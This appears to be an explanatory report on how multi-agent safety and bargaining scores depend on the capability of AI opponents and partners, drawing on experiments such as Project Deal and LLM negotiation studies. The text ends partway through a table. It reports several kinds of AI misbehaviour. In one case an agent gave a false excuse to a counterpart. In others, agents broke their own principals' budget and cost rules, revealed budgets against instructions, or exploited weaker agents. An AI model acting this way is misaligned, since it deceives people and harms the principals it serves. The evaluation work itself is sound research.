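# How Multi-Agent Safety Scores Depend on the Capability of Opponents and Partners

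## Why a multi-agent safety score depends on who is on the other side

Multi-agent safety evaluation tests AI agents in settings where they deal with other AI agents, such as haggling over a price, playing a repeated game, or making a group decision. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. The tests yield safety scores, which are numbers that summarise harmful or cooperative behaviour, such as the share of rounds in which an agent cooperated, how often it deceived, or how much of the gain from a deal it took from the other side. Researchers use these scores to compare models, but the comparison is difficult because each score depends on the behaviour of at least two agents. The scored agent is the one whose safety or cooperation the tester wants to measure. Any other agent in the interaction, whether opponent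 or partner, is a counterpart.

### What goes into the score

An ordinary single-agent test, say a set of mathematics problems, gives a score S(i, t) that depends on the model i and the task t. Two laboratories that run the same problems under the same conditions can put their results in one table. Once a second agent enters, the score becomes

S(i, j, g, r)

where i is the scored agent, j its counterpart, g the game with its rules and payoffs, and r the role that i plays. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, write the same dependence for agents that learn by trial and error. Each player's expected reward is a function of the game and of the joint policy, which is the full list of the players' rules for choosing actions. Change one entry in the list and every other player faces a different environment.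 A policy that works well against one set of co-players can be useless against another.

A model's score can also depend on its role, even when the game and the models stay fixed. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran ten language models through 22 social games and rated them on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a measure of relative strength. In one of the games, Resistance, hidden spies sabotage a team's missions. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of all ten models on the Resistance side (1296) but a middling one as a spy (1076). A single Resistance rating for GPT-5-mini would average two quite different abilities.

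Testers choose j in one of two ways. In self-play every participant runs on the same model, so j = i. In cross-play they pair different models. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, laid the pairings out in a grid and took the mean of the cells off the diagonal as the cross-play score. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, carry the idea over to language models and average over who plays which role:

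J(i, j) = ½ × [result with i in role 1 and j in role 2 + result with j in role 1 and i in role 2]

In these fully cooperative games, both players receive the same reward, so J(i, j) equals J(j, i). This number measures the pair's joint performance but doesn't show how much each player is responsible for it.

An agent's capability is how well it can pursue a goal it has, and researchers usually estimate it from a general benchmark, a rating or the model's tier in its developer's range. Its disposition is what it tends to do with that ability. Two agents may be equally able to invent a convincing lie while only one does so. An agent too weak to lie convincingly may have a clean record that reveals little about its disposition. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the scored agent and its counterpart.

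### A dilemma and a sale

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player always scores more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game dates from early 1950, when Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences.

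Repetition makes room for strategies that react. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. Robert Axelrod recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* how this rule, the simplest entry, won his first tournament of strategies, and then won a second whose entrants all knew the results of the first. Suppose a tester scores tit-for-tat by its cooperation rate over ten rounds, with the payoffs above:

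| Counterpart | Tit-for-tat's cooperation rate | Tit-for-tat's points | Counterpart's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10% | 9 | 14 |
| Cooperates for nine rounds, then defects | 100% | 27 | 32 |
| Also tit-for-tat, but defects once by mistake in round 3 | 60% | 26 | 26 |

The agent follows the same rule in every row. Against the unconditional defector, it cooperates in round 1 and then copies the opponent's defection in the other nine rounds. In the bottom row, a single slip by the counterpart sets off alternating retaliation that lasts until the end of the game. A reader who saw only the 100% and 10% results would probably think they came from two different agents, one trusting and one hostile.

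In bargaining, a reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 for a bicycle and its owner will sell it for $60 or more. Any price between those limits leaves both better off, and the $40 difference is the surplus, the total gain they divide. At a price of $80, each gains $20. At $90, the seller gains $30, or 75% of the surplus. If they do not agree on a price, neither gains anything.

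The seller's 75% is an outcome measure, a score based on who ended up with what. A conduct measure is based on what the agent did, such as whether it lied, threatened or broke a promise. A seller may get $90 by inventing a rival bidder, or by asking for $90 and meeting a buyer who agrees at once. The outcome measure is the same in both cases.

### Three ways in for the counterpart's capability

The ability of an opponent or partner can change an agent's safety score by changing the agent's opportunities to cause harm, by provoking different responses from it, or by making the joint task fail.

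Opportunity is the most obvious of these. A buyer who reveals a limit of $100 lets the seller ask for $99, while a more capable buyer would keep the limit private. Similarly, a deceptive agent succeeds more often when its partner is credulous. Outcome measures change with the partner or opponent even if the scored agent behaves the same way with everyone, whereas conduct measures change only if the agent adapts its behavior. He et al. report a large effect of this kind in Werewolves, a game in which a hidden minority tries to mislead the villagers about who they are. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models in the tournament but 37% in self-play, probably because GPT-5-mini was a better villager than many of the other models. As a villager, it cast 77% of its daytime votes for an actual werewolf, while the four smallest models did no better than chance. Because the game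 instructs werewolves to deceive, the 89% win rate reflects how well the deception worked and is not evidence that the model tends to deceive without being told to. Other relevant evidence comes from studies of deception between models of unequal ability and from bargaining experiments such as Project Deal, a marketplace for AI agents in which stronger agents got better prices than weaker ones.

The response route is the one in the tit-for-tat table, and most of the evidence for it comes from experiments on repeated games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Across the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after the other player had cooperated and in 4.5% after a defection, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated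 in 2.1% and 1.0%. If these rates are constant, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate in about 84% of rounds with a counterpart that cooperates nine times in ten, but in about 13% with one that cooperates once in ten. GPT-5 Nano would move only from 2% to 1%. Because the counterpart affects the two models' scores so differently, no single correction factor could correct both.

On this route, the counterpart's capability affects the score by changing the counterpart's moves. A weak model may misread the history and defect by accident, as in the table's last row, while a model that reasons further ahead may see that nobody can punish a defection in the final round. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at rates above 54% through round nine and at 0% in round ten. But a stronger counterpart usually differs in disposition as well. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted cooperation better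 than its size or reasoning ability did, and concluded that capability benchmarks do not reveal how cooperative a model is. An experiment that replaces a small counterpart with a large one therefore changes at least two things, capability and disposition, and either may shift the scored agent's cooperation rate.

A task can fail even when everyone means well. The buyer in the bicycle example might misunderstand an offer of $80 and walk away, so that a cooperative seller makes no sale. Partners' skill also affects scores in Hanabi, a card game in which teammates see each other's hands but not their own. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports average scores of 14.9 for teams of only Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for teams of only o4-mini. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-mini players scored in between, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary. Grok 3 Mini's score dropped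 in the mixed teams because its partners were weaker at the game, not because it had become a worse teammate. A Hanabi score is not a safety score, but an agent's score on any cooperation measure based on joint results can also fall because its partners are less capable. This problem comes up constantly in work on group decisions with members of mixed ability.

Two capable agents can also fail at a joint task because they follow different conventions. In the Cat & Dog game that Hayler and colleagues use, one player sees an animal and can either signal it with a light, which loses no points, or remove a wall so that the other player can see it, which loses 5. A correct guess then earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Strangers have not agreed what the light means, so the sound choice with a stranger is to remove the wall for a guaranteed net 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently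 used "light on" for the cat, which worked when it played with itself, but when it played with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 took "light on" to be the natural sign for a dog. The much smaller Qwen3-14B removed the wall. More reasoning effort made some models more likely to pick the safe option and others less likely, so a stronger partner is not reliably easier to coordinate with. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) uses the difference between average self-play and average cross-play scores to diagnose this problem. A large gap is a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions they share only with their training partners.

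### Why published scores do not yield a ranking

One model can look less cooperative than another only because of the opponent it faced. Suppose one report gives model A a cooperation rate of 10% and another gives model B 30%. A plays tit-for-tat and faced an unconditional defector, while B cooperates at random in three rounds out of ten against any opponent. Against an unconditional cooperator, A would score 100% and B 30%. Self-play would not solve this problem in general. Tit-for-tat and an agent that always cooperates both score 100% against themselves, but in ten rounds against a defector, tit-for-tat cooperates once, while the other agent cooperates every time and earns nothing.

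Existing benchmarks use different opponents. According to He and colleagues' survey of earlier game-based tests, Werewolf Arena mostly pits models against others of the same family, AvalonBench uses scripted bots, MAgIC uses GPT-4, and LLMArena uses GPT-3.5. A win rate on one of these tests therefore can't be converted into a win rate on another. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) notes that most studies of agents' behaviour run every agent on one base model. In its simulated social networks of mixed models, gpt-oss-20b drew 48% more comments from other agents than random mixing would predict when there were three models, and 93% more when there were four. Comments are not a safety measure, and the four-model runs left out one of the models in the three-model pool, but the excess for gpt-oss-20b nearly doubled when the other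 models changed.

Self-play can even reverse a ranking of models. Among the ten SocialGym models, GPT-5-mini has the lowest werewolf win rate in self-play, at 37%, and Gemma3-12B has the highest, at 90%. Ranking the models' skill at deception by these rates would put GPT-5-mini last, although its werewolves beat other models' villagers in 89% of games. In self-play, the werewolf and villager win rates add up to 100%, so they may not change when a model improves equally in both roles.

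The problem can arise within a single study. In Affonso's dataset, sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies. The headline contrast, 1.5% cooperation for GPT-5 Nano against 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, therefore compares models that faced different mixes of opponents. The direction of that contrast is reliable because GPT-5 Nano defects against nearly everyone. The gap of 30 percentage points between Anthropic's small Haiku models and its larger ones is harder to interpret. Affonso takes it as consistent with cooperation rising with model capacity, but the Haiku models also played models that almost always defect, and a model that reciprocates will cooperate less against such opponents. The published rates alone are not enough to work out how much of the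 gap is due to the models themselves.

Ratings that account for opponents' strength partly solve this problem for wins and losses. He et al. gave each model a balanced schedule of opponents and fitted such ratings. GPT-4o won 38% of its comparisons with stronger models and 63% with weaker ones, close to the 42% and 62% that its rating predicted. Refitting the ratings against only strong, medium or weak opponents moved them by 8 points on average. This method works because the better player is more likely to win. No similar rule predicts how an agent's rate of cooperation or deception changes with its counterpart's strength. The agent may be kind to the weak and wary of the strong, or the reverse. To find out, testers need either a cross-play matrix (a table of every agent's score with every other agent) or a background population (a fixed set of counterparts that every scored agent meets).

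## Stronger agents bargaining with weaker ones: how large the gap is

The most direct evidence on how much a capability gap hurts the weaker side comes from sales between stronger and weaker agents. *Project Deal* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices, and the answers became the instructions for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without asking their owners for approval.

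Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people met afterward to exchange the goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants did not learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until they had filled in a survey.

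### What a weaker agent cost

People differ in what they have to sell, so a plain average of Opus users against Haiku users would mix the effect of the model with the appeal of the goods. Anthropic therefore compared each participant's results across the two mixed runs, a method called person fixed effects. Someone who had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other brought the same belongings and instructions to both. Only that person's model, the mix of models among the other agents, and luck changed. Opus users completed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users. The p-value was 0.001, which means that a difference this large would turn up about once in a thousand experiments if the model had no effect. Two extra deals is a lot, because the four runs produced 782 deals in total, or five to six per person per run counting both purchases and sales.

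Some of that advantage probably came at the expense of the Haiku users, because if an Opus agent and a Haiku agent want the same bicycle, only one can buy it. The 2.07 figure therefore describes how the two groups divided the deals in a mixed market, and does not imply that giving everyone Opus would give everyone two more deals. The totals loosely fit this reading. The real all-Opus run had 186 deals, while the other three runs, two of them mixed, averaged about 199.

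Anthropic measured the effect on price by comparing sales of the same item, which controls for fixed traits such as quality. Across the four runs, 161 items sold at least twice. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). Each effect is about an eighth of the mean price, which was $20.05; the median was $12. Both estimates are rough, since their p-values imply 95% intervals of about $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller effect and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer effect.

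If the two effects simply add up, they predict how the price in each pairing differs from the price between two Opus agents:

| | Opus buyer | Haiku buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Opus seller | baseline | +$2.45 |
| Haiku seller | −$2.68 | −$0.23 |

Two Haiku agents should settle on almost the same price as two Opus agents, because the seller's weakness and the buyer's weakness cancel out. A tester who compared prices in an all-Haiku market and an all-Opus market would wrongly conclude that the model hardly matters, because the gap appears only when the two models trade in the same market.

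Some individual sales differ by much more than $2.68. An Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent offered the same ruby for $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained. A broken folding bike, with the same owner and the same buyer, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Anthropic also tested only the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through each model. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average (p = 0.011), or about $160 in total. Two differences as large as those for the ruby and the bike would make up more than a third of that total, so a few expensive items may account for much of the average difference.

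It is less clear whether a stronger agent also makes a sale more likely. An item offered by an Opus agent was 6.63 percentage points more likely to sell, but the result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.057), and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 13 points. The price estimates cover only items that sold, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might overstate the model's effect on price if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

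### Why the raw averages exaggerate the gap

Anthropic also reports plain average prices of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $5.55 more on average than Opus buyers did. This difference is more than twice the $2.45 that the item comparison gives for the same change of buyer, and it lies outside that estimate's margin of error. It also exceeds the $5.13 difference between the highest and lowest cells of the table above, even though both agents' models differ between those cells.

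The most likely reason is that the two averages cover different goods. Suppose a market trades only books at $10 and lamps at $40, and Haiku buyers overpay by $2.45 on either. If half the sales between Opus agents are books and half are lamps, their average price is $25. If Haiku buyers happen to buy six lamps for every four books, they pay $30.45 on average. The raw gap is then $5.45, and $3 of it comes from the extra lamps.

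Haiku agents may have bought more expensive goods because they were worse shoppers, in which case part of the $3 would also be an effect of the model, through what it chooses rather than how well it haggles. A Haiku buyer may also do especially badly against an Opus seller. Anthropic's regression adds separate effects for the buyer and the seller, so it would average out such a pairing effect. Testing for one would require an extra term for the combination of models. Until someone reports that test, $2.45 is the better estimate of how much more a weaker buyer pays, and the $5.55 should not appear in a comparison of models.

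### The people with weaker agents did not notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four runs and asked them to rate individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the fair midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also rated their satisfaction with their own deals on a seven-point scale. Opus users' ratings were 0.217 points higher than Haiku users', but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

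Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. A split this uneven would occur fairly often by chance, but 28 people are too few to detect a mild preference. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant.

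The fairness ratings have another weakness. If the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, bad deals for Haiku buyers and bad deals for Haiku sellers move the average in opposite directions, so the mean stays near 4 even if people notice both. The satisfaction scores and the rankings do not have this problem, and they also show no clear difference. The finding is therefore reasonably well supported, at least for a market in which the typical loss was a few dollars on a second-hand item, though a person might notice a proportionate loss on a car.

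Human approval is a poor way to detect this kind of disadvantage. A safety score based on users' fairness ratings would have scored the Opus and Haiku agents equally, although one group paid more and earned less.

### The model and its instructions

Some participants asked for a friendly negotiator and others for a hard one. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark who had asked for aggressive tactics. Those participants' items sold for about $6 more than others', but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.778).

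The two results do not establish that choosing a model matters and instructing it does not, because participants got their models at random but chose their own instructions. People who ask for a tough negotiator may differ from the rest in other ways, as their asking prices suggest.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal published in September, made the instructions part of the experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to swap the book for one they would like better. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is stronger evidence than Project Deal's because the people and their books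 stay the same across re-runs and repetition averages out much of the luck. The finding still applies only to the instructions Anthropic tried.

Agents in the book swap also scored low because they didn't know their owners' preferences well. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their owners, and little of it to how they traded. An agent can therefore negotiate well and still get a book its owner doesn't want, so a score based on how much owners like the result partly measures how well the interview captured their preferences.

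### Weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

Both of these markets used only Claude models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen family, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3. The goods were also much more expensive. They collected the retail prices of 100 real cars, electronic devices and properties, and had GPT-4o estimate each item's wholesale cost. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its own budget. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, on a sample of 50 products. For each product, the buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. A negotiation that reached 30 rounds without agreement counted as a failure.

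Their main measure is the price reduction rate:

price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

One of the products is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. If the agents agree on $25,000, the rate is 7.4%. A higher rate is better for the buyer and worse for the seller, so it measures how well each agent bargained.

To put a figure on the imbalance, Zhu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three others as weak ones, and looked at 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed:

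| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

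A weak buyer pays 1% or 2% more, while a weak seller gets 7% to 14% less. Part of this asymmetry arises because two DeepSeek-R1 agents agree on a price only 6% below retail, so even a buyer that wins no discount pays just 6.5% more than DeepSeek-R1 would. A weak seller can drop its price much further, since the wholesale cost of the Camry, for example, is 20% below its retail price. In Project Deal the seller and buyer effects were nearly equal, perhaps because used goods have no list price for both sides to start from.

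The 14% is a fall in price, although *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls it a loss in profit. The fall in profit can be far larger. On the Camry, a 6.1% discount leaves the seller about $3,750 above cost, while the 17.4% discount that GPT-3.5 conceded would leave about $715, which is 81% less profit for a 12% lower price.

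Zhu and colleagues picked DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent because it had done well in these same negotiations, so the table shows the size of the gap between good and bad negotiators but not that general capability causes it. A separate test of six Qwen models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, examines this more directly, and the larger models got better prices in both roles. The table's 39 cases exclude every negotiation that at least one pairing failed to complete. Because the average price was $1.4 million, the percentages in the last column mostly reflect property sales.

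In the full grid of pairings, changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. At least in these two slices of the grid, the discount depended more on the seller than on the buyer, which makes it a risky way to score buyers.

The ranking also depends on the outcome measure. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles, but its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget, and GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin on completed sales but completed few. Zhu and colleagues call the setting zero-sum, which is accurate for the price of an agreed deal, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But when a buyer values a car above its cost, a failed negotiation leaves both sides worse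 off, and a price measure computed only on completed deals leaves out that loss.

### When the agent harms its own user

Zhu and colleagues counted several ways in which agents in these negotiations lost money for their own principals, the people they act for. Buyers had instructions never to exceed their budget, and sellers never to sell below the wholesale cost. Qwen2.5-7B broke the buyer's rule in 11.8% of negotiations and the seller's in 7.9%. The rates were 6.3% and 5.8% for GPT-3.5, 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1, and 3.0% and 0.3% for o4-mini.

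These averages understate how often buyers overspend when their budget is below the retail price. No buyer went over a budget at or above the retail price, so all the breaches come from the three lower budgets, where Qwen2.5-7B's rate works out to nearly 20%. The lowest budget is deliberately set below the seller's cost, so any deal breaks at least one side's rule, and the right course is to walk away. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to a below-cost price in almost 18.5% of these cases. Even o4-mini occasionally did so, though it made no below-cost sales at the other budgets.

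Buyers with a budget above the retail price sometimes paid more than retail. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, the seller often asked early on for the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it despite instructions advising against this, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way. Weak buyers with small budgets tended to keep haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

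A price measure can miss such failures or even score them as successes. Stanford HAI describes an example in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that retailed for $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. The price reduction rate counts this as a 10% discount, even though the buyer is $400 over budget.

The rate of broken budgets measures the buyer's own conduct, but it still depends on the seller. A buyer that would overspend under pressure will stay within budget if its sellers concede early, and a buyer that reveals its budget loses nothing if the seller ignores the information. A breach rate measured against sellers that concede easily is therefore best read as a lower bound on the rate against tougher ones.

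### What these designs identify

The mixed runs of Project Deal assigned models to users at random, so the differences in deals and prices between Opus and Haiku users are effects of the model. Zhu and colleagues ran every pairing on the same products with the same instructions, which gives a similar assurance. But here too, changing the model changes disposition as well as capability. Haiku's low opening price for the ruby could come from a poor estimate of what rubies sell for, or from a tendency to be accommodating that a more capable model might share. The Qwen comparison reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it, since those models have the same developer and differ mainly in size.

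The prices also don't show how the stronger agent got them. An Opus agent sold the ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and finding several people who wanted it, which is ordinary good selling. Another agent, arranging a day out with an employee's dog, excused a slow reply by falsely saying it had been busy moving into a new place. The excuse had no visible effect on the terms. The two employees went through with the outing, so the message must have come from the real market, where every agent ran on Opus. A score based on prices would count the ruby sale against Opus and miss the false excuse.

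In Zhu and colleagues' data, o3 got the best prices, while Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5 most often broke an explicit rule. Jiaxin Pei, a co-author, told Stanford HAI that "stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal". To find out whether that involves misconduct, and whether Opus earned its extra $2.68 honestly, someone would have to count each model's false claims and threats in the messages.

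## Whether the bargaining gap grows with capability

Anthropic's Project Deal compared only two Claude models, so it cannot show whether the stronger side's advantage keeps growing as the capability gap widens. Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for a trend across more than 30 models and 5,000 negotiation games in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. They found that more capable agents raise the total gain and also take more of it from weaker counterparts. Some other researchers find that a model's developer predicts the split better than its capability does, and others find that more capable models do not bargain better. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measure capability in different ways.

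The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* on its website. A Princeton senior thesis from April 2026 with the same title covers the same three kinds of game: dividing a set of items, negotiating a treaty, and choosing which public projects to fund together.

### Measuring an unfair share

Zhang and colleagues measure capability in two ways. The first is the model's Elo rating on LMArena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of these votes. The second is the model's reasoning budget, the amount of text it may generate to think before it acts.

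To decide whether a stronger agent took too much, a tester needs a standard for a fair share. The thesis uses the Nash bargaining solution for the items and treaty games. This is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the agents get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and neither agent gets anything if they fail to agree. An even split gives the largest product, 50 × 50 = 2,500, so it is the fair baseline. A 65–35 split gives 2,275. An exploitation index measures how far an agent's payoff exceeds its baseline. In the simplest form of the index, a stronger agent that takes 65 units scores 15.

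The baseline moves if one side has a good outside offer. If the stronger agent could get 20 units elsewhere, the product becomes (x − 20) × (100 − x), where x is its share, and the maximum is at x = 60. Taking 65 is then 5 units above the baseline. A tester who forgot the outside offer would set the baseline at 50 and measure 15 units of exploitation instead of 5.

For the public projects, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays in proportion to what the project is worth to them. If a $100 project is worth $90 to one participant and $60 to the other, their fair contributions are $60 and $40.

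### More surplus and more extraction

Zhang and colleagues report that joint efficiency, the share of the possible total gain that the agents realise, rises with capability, but so does the amount stronger agents extract from weaker ones. The weaker side can therefore end up worse off. Suppose two weak agents find 80 of 100 possible units and get 40 each. A strong agent then replaces one of them, and the total rises to 95. If the strong agent takes 60, the weak one gets 35, which is 5 less than before. If it takes 50, the weak one gets 45 and both sides gain. Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, in which someone gains and nobody loses. They also place the crossover from fair to exploitative play within the range of current frontier models, so some current models are at risk too.

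The trend differs between games, and the two versions of the work describe the treaty game differently. The ICML abstract says treaty bargaining is more stable under capability gaps than the other two games. The thesis abstract lists treaties and item allocation among the games with the strongest signs of exploitation. Both could be true if the total gain from treaties falls little when abilities differ, but the stronger side still takes more than its fair share. The results may also have changed as the project grew. Until someone reconciles the two accounts, it isn't safe to choose treaty games as a test that is robust to capability gaps.

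In the thesis, agents in the public-projects game had trouble coordinating when money was scarce. A group that cannot agree on any project produces little for a strong member to take, so a low exploitation score there may reflect failed coordination rather than restraint by the strong member. A second abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, on the ICML site, adds that payoffs stop rising steadily with capability when competition is high. The general finding is therefore a trend over many pairings and settings, which isn't enough to forecast the result for one pair of models in one game.

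Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of agents, up to ten. The thesis calls its results for groups of more than two agents preliminary. In these groups, the capability advantage can persist and sometimes grows, through coalitions and through agents settling on an obvious proposal.

### Who creates the surplus and who gets it

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, dispute that greater capability gives a model an advantage in bargaining. They tested a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the developer of Qwen). In each negotiation, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer resells them for $60. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand averages 80 units or 40. The prompts also give each side a discount factor, which sets how patient it is. At 0.9, a profit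 loses 10% of its value with each round of delay.

When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, flagships realised 98.9% of the possible joint profit, mid-tier models 96.4% and baseline models 91.0%. Liang and Xu analysed four factors (capability tier, patience, demand and who proposes first), which together explain only 7.1% of the total variation in efficiency. They attribute about 66% of that explained variation to capability, or 4.7% of the total. Most of the remaining variation is between repeated runs and between models in the same tier. Among baseline models, for example, GPT-4o-mini realised 84.6% of the possible joint profit and Gemini-2.5-Flash 98.7%.

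The 66% also leaves out the clearest effect of capability, because Liang and Xu calculated it only on deals that were profitable for both sides. Baseline models agreed to a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. The failures came mostly from the two models without a reasoning mode, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini-2.5-Flash, which has a reasoning mode, failed in 2.9%. However, the advantage in efficiency disappears when the surplus is discounted for delay. Flagships took the most rounds to agree and kept 65.3% of the possible surplus, almost the same as the baseline models' 65.4%.

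The division of the surplus, by contrast, varies more between providers than between capability tiers. In self-play, the buyer received 38% to 42% of the surplus with OpenAI's three models, 44% to 54% with Google's, and 53% to 91% with Alibaba's. Differences between providers account for about 64% of the variation among these nine averages, differences between tiers for 16%, and particular combinations of provider and tier for the rest. Because each model bargained against itself, these results show only how far its bargaining favours the buyer or the seller.

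That tilt towards the buyer can distort exploitation indices. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, gave the buyer 91.4% in self-play. With a fair share of 50%, that would count as 41 points of exploitation between two copies of the same model. Testing every pair in both roles and averaging the results removes this error, because the tilt helps a model as buyer and hurts it equally as seller.

### What happened when the models differed

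Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with its smaller relative GPT-5-mini. The buyer's share of the surplus was:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Averaged over the two roles, GPT-5.2 takes about 58.5% of the surplus when bargaining with GPT-5-mini. This supports Zhang and colleagues, since the larger model of the same family does better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average as the seller, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 earned more partly by holding out longer, for 2.46 rounds rather than 2.03.

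How much an agent gains from an upgrade depends on its opponent. A buyer upgraded from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gains 10.4 percentage points against a GPT-5-mini seller but only 2.7 against a GPT-5.2 seller. A seller given the same upgrade gains more against the stronger buyer, 14.4 points compared with 6.7 against the weaker one. The buyer's results fit the description "stronger agents exploit weaker ones", but much of the seller's gain comes from protecting itself against a strong buyer. A score based only on shares would treat exploitation and defence alike.

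Flagship models from different companies produced gaps of similar size. The next table gives the buyer's share again, with self-play on the diagonal. The 59.1% for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 is inferred from Liang and Xu's averages.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
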